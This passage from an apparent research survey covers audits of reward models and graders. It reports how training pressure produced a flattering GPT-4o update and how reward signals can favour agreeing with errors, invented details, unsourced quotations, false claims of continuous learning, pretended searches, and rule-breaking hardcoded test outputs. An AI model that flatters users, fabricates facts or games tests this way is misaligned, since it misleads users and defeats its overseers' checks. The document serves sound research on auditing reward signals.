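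Among annotators in the United States, however, the margin for invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, so some annotators may prefer answers that agree with errors even though the dataset's overall margin is small. The U.S. figure comes from 375 pairs derived from only 125 choices among four answers, and its 95% interval extends at least 7 points in each direction. To find out how the instructions affect raters' choices, researchers would have to give the same pairs to similar raters under two sets of instructions.

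### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows how users' ratings can change a reward signal. An update dated April 25, 2025 made the model so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said it would revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

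OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on sycophancy*. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. Another change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to answers in ChatGPT. Together, the changes weakened the primary reward signal, which OpenAI said "had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*).

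Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight stays the same. Suppose a developer adds together two nearly uncorrelated scores with equal standard deviations. The standard deviation of the sum is then about √2 times that of either score. GRPO divides by this larger number, so each point of the old score counts for about 29% less. If the old score favored corrections by 0.5 standard deviations and the new one favored agreement by 0.8, the combined reward would favor agreement by about 0.2 standard deviations. Auditing only the old signal would still show a preference for corrections.

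Thumbs ratings could easily favor agreement. A user who believes that lightning never strikes twice has no reason to click thumbs-down when the model replies "Good thinking!" Raters who compare two answers may see the mistake pointed out in one of them, but a thumbs rating usually concerns a single answer. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who noted that the GPT-4o update was the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs data. He considered any use of such data risky.

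According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, offline evaluations did not catch the problem before the release. OpenAI had told its testers to focus on tone and style and had not asked them to look for sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, in which a small share of users try the new model.

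Those A/B tests were a weak check on this fault. OpenAI's measures included thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved. The testers' impressions were more independent of the training signal. OpenAI calls such impressions "vibe checks" and uses them to find problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss (quoted in Willison, 2025).

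OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and thought each of the combined changes may have contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that thumbs data caused the flattery.

### Do people reward agreement more when the prompt is their own?

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating comes from the user who holds the belief in question, and that user may reward agreement more than a stranger would. Sharma and colleagues expected the crowdworkers in their misconception test to be more reliable judges because the misconceptions were not their own.

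There is some indirect support for the conjecture that people reward agreement *more* when they are personally involved. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarize it, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that users can prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with other people. Direct support would require a comparison with people who are not personally involved.

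The dataset audit allows a rough comparison, since Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users while HH-RLHF asks crowdworkers to play the part of users. On invalid moral claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, which fits the conjecture. Over all claims, however, both groups chose the more agreeable answer equally often, excluding ties. The two datasets also differed in their prompts and in the models that answered them.

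A direct test would be to show the same two answers, with the same instructions, to the person who wrote the prompt and to a stranger. If prompt writers chose the agreeing answer 60% of the time and strangers 50%, about 390 choices from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. Detecting a five-point difference with the same probability would take about 1,560 choices from each group. Neither Sharma and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran this comparison.

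### Values inherited from pretraining

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model's scores depend on its base model, the language model the developer started from. The study compared reward models built on Meta's Llama family of open models with others built on Google's Gemma family.

Their method grew out of an earlier study, in which Christian and other researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across ten leading reward models, the base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how much their token rankings differed.

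The 2026 study measured this with a dictionary from psychology. The dictionary lists words about agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and words about communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Ten reward models scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question. Half of the versions asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

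When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. If the models simply gave certain words high scores regardless of the question, the differences would not have reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

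Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the base models, using the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty in reverse. If Gemma were the base policy π_G and training had turned it into Llama, π_L, the reward responsible would be

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi_L(y)}{\pi_G(y)} + \text{constant}$$

This log ratio can be large even for words that both models would almost never produce. If one model gives a word a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9, but the difference has no visible effect on behavior. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. A word with probabilities of 5% under Gemma and 40% under Llama scores 0.225 × 2.08 ≈ 0.47, while the rare word from the first example scores almost zero.

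Among the 85,517 tokens shared by a small Llama and a small Gemma model, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the difference generally grew with model size. The agency and communion pattern also appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models, before any instruction tuning.

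To separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over about the first third of training. It then stopped narrowing and never closed.

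They also used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection. The amount of data mattered more than its source, and reducing the gap between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. All four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on the Skywork collection, which is smaller than that.

A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favored communion words more strongly than the Gemma one, and it still differed from the other two after training on 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That developer's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve the base model's values.

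This inheritance probably happens because comparisons constrain the scores only on the kinds of text they cover. A dataset about recipes, code and travel plans may contain no comparison of freedom with love, in which case the reward model's scores on that question depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, but real datasets are limited, so two reward models can learn from the same raters and still disagree. An auditor who has checked a preference dataset therefore still has to test each reward model trained on it.

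Inheritance could also strengthen a habit that the policy already has. Suppose the policy and the reward model share a base model, and the reward is r(y) = h(y) + c log π_base(y), where h is what the raters taught it and c is the strength of the inherited part. Putting this into the formula for the trained policy gives

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\beta c}\, e^{\beta h(y)}$$

A prompt might have two possible answers, one agreeing answer with a probability of 60% and one correction with a probability of 40%. If raters are indifferent between them and βc is 0.5, agreement rises to about 65%. The drift penalty doesn't remove this effect, because it only pulls the policy back toward the base model's original behavior.

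Christian and colleagues did not test whether reward models inherit a tendency to agree. They studied one-word answers about values, although the earlier study had found similar patterns in answers of several tokens. Perez and colleagues found that base models can be sycophantic before any reinforcement learning, which makes such inheritance plausible. Christian and colleagues have published their trained reward models, so an auditor could give the Llama, Gemma and Qwen versions Fein and colleagues' questions with wrong suggestions from the user and see whether the base model affects how often the reward models follow those suggestions.

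## Do reward models and graders favor honest answers?

A reward signal can favor falsehoods even when the user has no opinion to agree with. Suppose a user asks what year a small town's library opened, and the policy's best guess is 1931. It could answer "1931", "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1931", or "I don't know". It could also write that the mayor cut the ribbon on a sunny morning in May 1931, although it has no information about a ceremony. Which answer is honest depends on how sure the policy is.

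Auditors have tested whether reward signals favor admitting uncertainty, whether they favor stated confidence that fits the facts, and whether they penalize invented details.

### Hedged answers and direct ones

Fein and colleagues began with the order in which a sound reward model should rank four answers, provided it is capable of answering the question itself. Let C be a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Then

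$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

A direct correct answer ranks first because a needless hedge makes a correct answer less useful. A direct wrong answer ranks last because it gives the user no warning to check it. A hedged correct answer ranks above a hedged wrong one, so a correct answer should beat a wrong one however either is phrased.

This experiment used the same five reward models and four datasets as the sycophancy experiment. The table gives results for math and for PlausibleQA's factual questions. The last column shows how far accuracy fell, averaged over all four datasets, when the correct answer included the hedge. Accuracy is how often the correct answer outscored a direct wrong one.

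| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong, math | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong, PlausibleQA | Hedged correct beats direct wrong, math | Hedged correct beats direct wrong, PlausibleQA | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27% | 31% | 32% | 40% | 9.4 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 2% | 6% | 25% | 24% | 30.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 3% | 24% | 47% | 63% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 6% | 63% | 35% | 78% | 22.6 |
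| Skywork, Llama 8B | 1% | 8% | 27% | 67% | 27.1 |

Overall, all five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the required order. The only exception on any individual dataset was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On math, every model chose the direct wrong answer more often than the hedged correct one. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but it was only about 50% even without a hedge.

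The hedge's extra words might explain part of the penalty, but they can't easily explain DeBERTa's. DeBERTa gave padded solutions higher scores in the length test, yet it still gave the shorter, direct answers higher scores here.

A reward model that resists sycophancy can still penalize hedging, so an audit that tests only for sycophancy can miss the problem. On PlausibleQA, the Skywork Llama model resisted most wrong suggestions from users, yet it preferred the direct version of a wrong answer to a hedged version about 92% of the time.

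### When is a preference for directness legitimate?

Some preference for directness is reasonable. A user who asks for the boiling point of water gains nothing from "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging can also be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose 80% of the direct answers in a preference dataset are correct, but only 50% of the hedged ones. A reward model that can't check the facts will pick the correct answer more often if it scores direct answers higher.

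A policy trained on that score can get the higher reward by dropping the hedge, even though its answer is just as likely to be wrong.

To tell a legitimate preference from pressure against honesty, an auditor needs two reward gaps, both from matched pairs. Let c be the cost of hedging a correct answer, r(C) − r(C+U), and let g be the gain from hedging a wrong one, r(I+U) − r(I). If the policy's answer has a probability p of being correct, adding the hedge changes the expected reward by

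$$(1-p)\,g - p\,c$$

When c and g are both positive, hedging raises the expected reward whenever p is below g/(g + c). With c = 0.2 and g = 0.6, for example, a policy gets a higher expected reward by hedging if it is less than 75% sure. But if g is negative and c is positive, hedging lowers the expected reward at every level of confidence, so even a policy with a 5% chance of being right about the library would get a higher expected reward by stating the year without hedging. A positive c alone therefore doesn't indicate a problem, and the auditor should check whether g is positive or negative.

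Fein and colleagues published win rates rather than gaps, but the win rates suggest that g was negative on math for the four newer models. Each scored the direct version of a wrong answer higher in at least 94% of pairs.

A reward model might favor a directly stated wrong answer simply because it mistakes that answer for a correct one. Fein and colleagues' data allow a check of this explanation, because they separated the questions on which each reward model ranked the correct answer first, when no answers were hedged, from those on which it did not. In the second group, the reward model scores the correct answer as if it were wrong, so a consistent model would score that answer higher when it is hedged.

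The AllenAI model did this on PlausibleQA. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 85% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 24% of the time when it had not. The Skywork Llama model hardly distinguished the two cases. It preferred the direct version 99% and 87% of the time on PlausibleQA, and 100% of the time in both cases on math. Its preference looks like a general penalty on hedging, while AllenAI's on factual questions mostly follows what its scores imply is true. (Fein and colleagues could largely remove the penalty by editing the models' internal activations.)

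These tests depend on which answers the reward model can identify as correct, but whether a hedge is honest depends on how reliably the policy can answer the question. An auditor could estimate this by sampling 20 answers to each question and counting the correct ones. If the policy gets the library's opening year right in 6 of 20 samples, a hedge is warranted, and if it gets the year right in all 20, a hedge is unnecessary. A reward signal that supported honesty would score hedged answers above confident ones in the first case and below them in the second. One that scored hedged answers lower in both cases would train the policy to sound equally sure in both.

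### Confidence labels

A policy can also state its confidence in an answer as a number. These numbers are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested earlier reward models for a preference between high and low stated confidence.

The researchers used RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs with one answer labeled chosen and the other rejected. They added an instruction telling the assistant to state its confidence, and appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. In two conditions, the reward model compared two copies of the same answer, one with a high score and one with a low score, so the copies differed only in that number.

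The two models in the main experiment, ArmoRM and Tulu 2 DPO, consistently preferred the high score on both chosen answers, where that is reasonable, and rejected ones. Tulu 2 DPO is a policy that learned directly from comparisons, and its probabilities can serve as a reward. When the researchers gave the chosen answer the low score and the rejected answer the high one, the rejected answer won substantially more often than it had without scores.

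Two features of the design weaken the result somewhat. A rejected answer may have lost because of its tone or length rather than because it was false, so high confidence in it might be justified. A reward model might also treat "10" as a quality score. Fein and colleagues used "low", "medium" and "high" in their version of the test because they had found that some reward models favor particular numbers on a scale.

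Leng and colleagues also used CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, to compare models before and after preference training. The models stated a wide range of confidence scores before the training and mostly high ones after it. In the researchers' own training runs, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model generally made answers more accurate but confidence less well calibrated. Calibration was better when they first trained the reward model to prefer low confidence scores on rejected answers, which suggests the reward contributed to the worse calibration.

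Fein and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly different measure. For each question, they recorded whether the reward model ranked the correct answer first and which of the three labels it preferred on that answer, then correlated the two. A reward model that preferred "high" when it ranked the correct answer first, and another label when it didn't, would have a correlation near 1. The Skywork Llama model came closest, at 0.35. The AllenAI model had 0.27, the larger Skywork Qwen model 0.18, the smaller one 0.07, and DeBERTa 0.00.

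In the better models, the preferred label is only weakly correlated with what the model can get right. The correlation doesn't show how often a model preferred each label. A reward model could prefer "high" on 95% of questions and still have a positive correlation, if it got most of the other 5% wrong. So all five of these models could still lean toward high confidence, as Leng and colleagues found reward models do.

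The wording of the test also matters. The Skywork Llama model had the best result with labels, but it almost always penalized the sentence "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". If a policy hedges in sentences, an audit should test hedges written that way.

### Invented details

A well-calibrated model can still make up facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would have a calibration error of zero if it answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time. An audit therefore has to test separately whether a reward signal favors made-up facts.

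Wang and colleagues did this with questions about plausible-sounding events that never happened. Their automatic search for biases had found that the reward model favored unsourced quotations from officials on these questions, so they wrote a broader description of the bias by hand and tested that. They had language models rewrite answers to include specific false details about the event that were not obviously wrong. They instructed the models to keep to the usual limits on length, style and tone, and not to change whether the answer complied with the request.

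The reward model was the same Skywork Llama model, which Wang and colleagues call Skywork-V2-8B. It scored answers with fabricated details 2.52 ± 0.51 points higher than answers without them. This effect was larger than that of any of the seven formatting habits they measured on the same model, including lists in how-to guides, although those tests used different prompts. The language-model judge preferred the fabricated version only 15.6% of the time.

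Because the rewriters had to preserve whether the answer complied, the pairs compare a less detailed answer with a more detailed one whose added details are false. They don't compare an invented story with a plain statement that no such event took place. The result could reflect a general preference for specific answers in a reward model that can't look anything up.

The auditor could test that explanation with a control, adding true details to answers about real events and measuring the gap again. If true details also raised the score by about 2.5 points, the reward model would be rewarding specificity whether or not the details were accurate. Training could still teach a policy to invent details, but the remedy would be to give the reward signal a way to check facts, because a penalty on specific details would also discourage accurate ones.

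The search turned up two related habits that the reward model favored and the judge opposed:

- quoting a named official or agency as evidence, with no citation
- claiming to "continuously learn" from interactions, in answers to questions about the assistant's own nature.

In answers that Wang and colleagues sampled from six open models, the unsourced quotation appeared 1.6% of the time and the claim to learn continuously 10.2% of the time. For equal reward gaps, the initial selection pressure on a habit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its frequency, so the pressure on the second is almost six times as large. Another dishonest habit, pretending to have run a search and reporting the findings, appeared in 14.8% of answers, but the test showed no significant preference for or against it.

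All these results come from one reward model, and Wang and colleagues warn that a policy trained with it might not develop the same tendencies.

### Graders that score only right or wrong

An automatic checker can discourage honesty through the way it assigns points, even if it doesn't favor confident prose. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, make this argument about graders that give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to everything else, including "I don't know".

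If a policy assigns probability p to its guess being correct, its expected score is p points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing therefore has the higher expected score at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the policy assigns to the possible answers.

Suppose that in GRPO training, eight answers to the library question consist of one correct guess, four wrong guesses and three admissions of ignorance. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct guess gets an adjusted score of +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38 each. Training therefore discourages the admissions as much as the wrong guesses, while guesses as a group have an average adjusted score of +0.23.

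Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for errors. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), the expected score of a guess is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

Multiplying by 1 − t turns this into p − t, so a guess pays only if the policy's confidence exceeds t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, and a guess at 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

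| Chance that the guess is correct | No penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.75, penalty 3 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Abstaining earns 0 in every column. With a penalty of 3, the three admissions in the GRPO example would each get an adjusted score of +0.83, the wrong guesses −0.98 and the correct guess +1.44.

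The argument is mainly about benchmarks, the public tests developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential ones and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10 using a rubric. An answer that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a "fair" answer with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may score below an invented answer. This is inferred from the rubric's wording, and an auditor could test it by having the model score both answers.

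The paper's claim that benchmarks help hallucination persist is based on this survey and the proof, without a training experiment. It assumes that developers choose models and methods by their benchmark scores. Training rewards affect behavior more directly, because the model is optimized to increase the checker's score.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the guesses originate in pretraining, before any right-or-wrong grading, even when the training text has no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. A grader then strengthens or weakens a habit of guessing that the policy already has. This also limits how much a better grader can help, because a policy that almost never says "I don't know" produces few such answers to reinforce.

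### Problems with crediting abstention

A penalty for errors requires a reliable checker. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of short factual answers, notes that a valid answer can fail an exact-match check because it is missing from the list of accepted answers. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers. At t = 0.9, where an answer marked wrong loses 9 points, a policy that is certain and correct expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points, the same as if it had abstained. If it has any real doubt, it should abstain. A lenient judge has the opposite effect, because accepting wrong answers raises the expected score for guessing.

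A large penalty could also stop a policy from learning. On a hard math problem that it solves 5% of the time, an attempt under t = 0.75 earns −2.8 on average. The policy may learn to abstain before training has reinforced its rare correct solutions. A grader without penalties would reward those solutions and might eventually produce a policy that solves the problem. A developer might reasonably leave errors unpenalized while teaching a skill and add the penalty later, or apply it only to questions about facts that reasoning can't recover.

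No single confidence threshold is right for every question, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong dose of medicine does more harm than a wrong opening year for a library. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real-world harm impractical because they depend on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating the threshold in each prompt instead, so that a single policy can do well at every level of risk. They also concede that some responses don't fit the categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know". Their scheme doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones, and a policy can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question. For the library, "sometime around 1930" might be the most useful honest answer, but a checker that accepts only a specific year would mark it wrong.

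Some training methods from 2026 build abstention into the objective. *CalibraRL* (2026) covers policies that answer questions from supplied documents or say "I don't know". It aims to encourage correct answers and appropriate abstention while discouraging errors and unnecessary abstention. To judge when abstention is appropriate, it estimates the policy's confidence from the average probability the policy gave to the tokens in its answer. This takes no extra samples, but predictable tokens can raise the average even when the policy has low confidence in the token that carries the answer. If five predictable tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and the token that carries the answer has 0.2, the average is about 0.86.

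An auditor also has to check that a policy applies the threshold and doesn't just abstain more often when a prompt mentions penalties. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on scoring rules stated to open models, makes this distinction in its title. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds. A policy that abstained on 30% of questions at each of t = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 would be ignoring the threshold, even if each abstention looked honest.

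## Do reward models and automatic checkers favor rule-following and moral conduct?

Matched pairs can also test whether a reward signal favors good conduct. If a user asks how to sneak into a concert, or a coding task forbids editing the tests, the auditor can compare the rewards for a response that meets a standard of conduct and one that doesn't. Choosing that standard is difficult because nearly everyone condemns some acts, people sincerely disagree about others, and a rule such as "don't edit the tests" applies only because someone stated it.

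### Moral judgments as preference pairs

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, converted existing datasets about social behavior into pairs that a reward model can score. Three of the datasets label one option in each pair as better:

- Gretel, a safety dataset with a safe and an unsafe response to each of 1,183 prompts
- Moral Stories, with 1,000 short stories in which a character either follows or breaks a social norm
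- ETHICS, with about 25,000 pairs on justice, duty, virtue, everyday moral judgment and which of two situations is more pleasant.

The first version of the study tested five older reward models and two chat models used as reward models. The best accuracy was 70.5% on safety, 69.6% on Moral Stories and 66.5% on ETHICS, compared with 50% for random choice. Beaver, one of the models in Shapira and colleagues' sycophancy test, preferred the safe response only 14% of the time.

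A revised version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five stronger reward models. The last two columns of the table show how often each model preferred the stereotype in StereoSet, a dataset in which one sentence fits a stereotype and another contradicts it. These rates are converted from the log-odds in the paper.

| Reward model | Safety | Moral Stories | ETHICS | Prefers gender stereotype | Prefers racial stereotype |
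|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 88% | 90% | 70% | 63% | 44% |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 92% | 91% | 72% | 64% | 43% |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 85% | 90% | 74% | 67% | 46% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 88% | 88% | 75% | 52% | 33% |
| Eurus, 7B | 84% | 95% | 72% | 64% | 50% |

The stronger models usually preferred the better conduct, so the poor results in the first version don't apply to reward models in general. But some of these accuracies are hard to interpret.

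In one of the Moral Stories, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, but he sees his partner's. If he follows the norm, he buys a new toothbrush and a coworker compliments his teeth. If he breaks it, he uses his partner's toothbrush, and she finds out and ends the relationship. The reward model scores the action and consequence together, so it could choose correctly here just by favoring good outcomes. Scoring the actions alone would test whether it does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also left the norm out of the prompt to test whether reward models favor acceptable behavior without a stated rule. High accuracy on these stories therefore doesn't show that a model would favor obeying a developer's written rule.

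Some of the apparent failures on ETHICS came from the format. On everyday moral judgments, the five models were right 48% to 76% of the time. In those pairs, the user always asked whether "the following action" was morally acceptable, and the assistant's reply described the action. About half of the pairs also joined unrelated stories. When the researchers paired only near-identical descriptions and had the user ask for an example of an acceptable action, accuracy rose to between 96% and almost 100%. With the new pairs and the old question, accuracy ranged from 39% to 89%, so better pairing alone was not enough. Long Reddit posts remained difficult even with the new wording. An auditor who converts a dataset into pairs should therefore try several prompts before concluding that a reward model does not favor moral conduct.

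The evidence for a preference for gender stereotypes is stronger. Four of the five models chose the stereotype in 63% to 67% of gender pairs, and the same four preferred stereotypes about occupations. For race, four of the five tended to choose against the stereotype. These preferences partly cancel in an average, so the Skywork model looks neutral overall. It chose the stereotype in 51% of all pairs, but in 64% of gender pairs and 43% of race pairs.

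Across 24 models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a benchmark of general quality, were more accurate on all three labeled datasets but no better at avoiding gender stereotypes. Models can also go too far in avoiding stereotypes. OffsetBias, a reward model trained on debiased data, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotypical one in 69% of pairs.

Tests that change only a pronoun were less stable. The Skywork model scored "he" higher than "she" in about 73% of pairs, but this fell to 61% when the prompt included an instruction to complete the sentence. Changing only the batch size altered between 2% and 20% of the models' choices, so small differences on this test mean little.

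### Requests for help with wrongdoing

One topic in Wang and colleagues' automatic search was requests for help with common unethical acts, such as cheating on a test or getting into a cinema without paying. The Skywork reward model they tested favored answers that described the mistakes by which people get caught, while the language-model judge opposed them. On its face, this is a preference for helping wrongdoers. The results for the three rewriters are less clear:

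| Rewriter | Reward gap for adding the description | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.87 ± 0.65 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.57 ± 0.71 | 57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.12 ± 0.46 | 21% |

Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly both raised the reward and made the response worse in the judge's view. With Haiku's rewrites, the judge slightly preferred the addition, and with Grok's, the reward barely changed. The finding passed the significance test because the higher reward and the judge's lower preference each held for at least two rewriters, but not the same two.

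In each of the paper's examples, the original answer refuses in a sentence or two, and the rewrite keeps the refusal and adds a sentence about how people get caught. Both answers refuse, so the reward model may simply have scored an answer with some content above a bare refusal. Adding a short checklist for *reporting* the behavior to the platform or the police also raised the reward, by 0.58 to 2.07 points depending on the rewriter. A preference for helping wrongdoers would not obviously explain that increase. An auditor could test whether added content alone explains the higher scores by adding an equally long, harmless sentence, such as advice on buying a ticket, and checking whether the reward rises by as much.

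Even a general preference for added content could do harm in training. In Wang and colleagues' samples from open models, 5.5% of answers to these requests already described how people get caught, and none contained a checklist for reporting the behavior. Training would therefore mainly reinforce the harmful addition at first.

### Contested values

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines values on which people disagree. It starts from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and other subjects in many countries. Researchers use ten of the survey's questions to place people on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize autonomy and quality of life.

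For each question, GPT-4o wrote two answers to a related user prompt, one reflecting each side. It then rewrote both answers in 16 styles, so that length or warmth wouldn't determine the result. Four language-model judges and two Skywork reward models chose between the answers without any information about the user.

All six favored answers that placed less importance on God and respect for authority and expressed less national pride. They also favored quality of life over security. Their preferences differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Overall, they leaned strongly toward secular values and moderately toward self-expression.

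These results come from few conversations. Each of the ten survey questions had only one user prompt, so an unusually good answer on one side could affect the result for that question. The two answers also didn't always take opposite positions. On abortion, one was just more neutral than the other.

An auditor looking for pressure against ethics needs a standard that people with different politics and religions share, such as not helping someone steal. A reward signal that favors helping a thief violates that standard. People share no comparable standard for how much children should respect authority, so a reward signal that leans either way on that question isn't wrong in itself, and a preference for secular answers isn't pressure against ethics. An audit can report whose views the reward signal favors, but the developer has to decide whether that preference is acceptable.

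Of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents whom Ghate and colleagues classified, 29% held secular and self-expression values, the combination that the models favored. The largest group, at 41%, held traditional and survival values. These figures don't settle which values a reward model should favor, because one that favored the largest group would still put pressure on the policy to disagree with everyone else. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) also found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups on controversial topics, and that prompting the models with a target group's perspective doesn't fully correct this.

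A developer could try to make the reward depend on each user's values. Ghate and colleagues found that the best models chose the right answer less than 75% of the time when given a full profile of the user, but more than 99% of the time when the profile contained only the relevant facts. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, the models usually chose the one that matched the style.

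Audits also need to label whether each adaptation to a user is valid. Choosing the answer that fits a user's religious values may be a reasonable way to respect disagreement, but doing the same for a user's factual belief about lightning is sycophancy.

### Testing a stated rule

The lower weight on authority in *EVALUESTEER* doesn't mean that reward models favor disobedient assistants. An answer can follow every instruction from the developer and still recommend raising children to question authority. To test rule-following directly, an auditor has to put a rule in the prompt.

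The design with two prompts and two fixed answers works here. Take the pharmacy that forbids its assistant to state doses, and a user who asks about a common painkiller. One answer gives the correct dose and the other refers the user to the pharmacist. The auditor scores both answers with and without the rule in the prompt:

| | Answer gives the dose | Answer refers to the pharmacist |
|---|---|---|
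| No rule in the prompt | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Rule against stating doses | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In this invented example, giving the dose is ahead by 1.2 points without the rule, which is reasonable because it is more useful. With the rule, it is ahead by 0.3 points. The rule affects the reward model's scores but has too little weight, so training on the prompt with the rule would still favor breaking it. An audit should report both the 0.9-point change and the remaining 0.3-point lead, because they point to different problems. If the rule had not changed the gap, the reward model might not be using the instruction at all.

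### What a test-only checker rewards

In coding tasks, the rule often concerns how a program passes its tests. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts invoices by date and forbids writing the expected outputs into the code. One solution sorts any list of invoices, while another contains the outputs for the test cases and fails on everything else. A checker that only runs the tests gives both 1 point.

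The matched pair shows no gap, so the checker seems neutral about the rule. In the policy's own samples, however, solutions that break the rule may pass more often than honest ones. If rule-breaking attempts always pass and honest attempts pass with probability h, the mean reward gap in favor of breaking the rule is

$$1 - h$$

The gap is close to zero on easy tasks and close to 1 on very hard ones.

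Suppose GRPO draws eight attempts, of which one breaks the rule and passes, two pass honestly and five fail honestly. The average score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each pass gets an adjusted score of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. The seven honest attempts therefore average −0.18, compared with +1.29 for the rule-breaking one. The honest passes score as high as the rule-breaking attempt, but the honest failures lower the honest average, and no rule-breaking attempt fails. Grading factual answers as simply right or wrong encourages guessing over admitting ignorance for a similar reason.

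The formula for training under a drift penalty gives the size of the effect. The values in the table are for an assumed optimization strength of β = 3 and an assumed policy that initially breaks the rule in 5% of attempts.

| Honest attempts that pass | Rule-breaking after training |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 27% |

An auditor who tested only matched pairs, or only easy tasks, would therefore miss most of the pressure. To estimate it, the auditor needs to know how often honest and rule-breaking attempts pass on tasks as hard as those in training.

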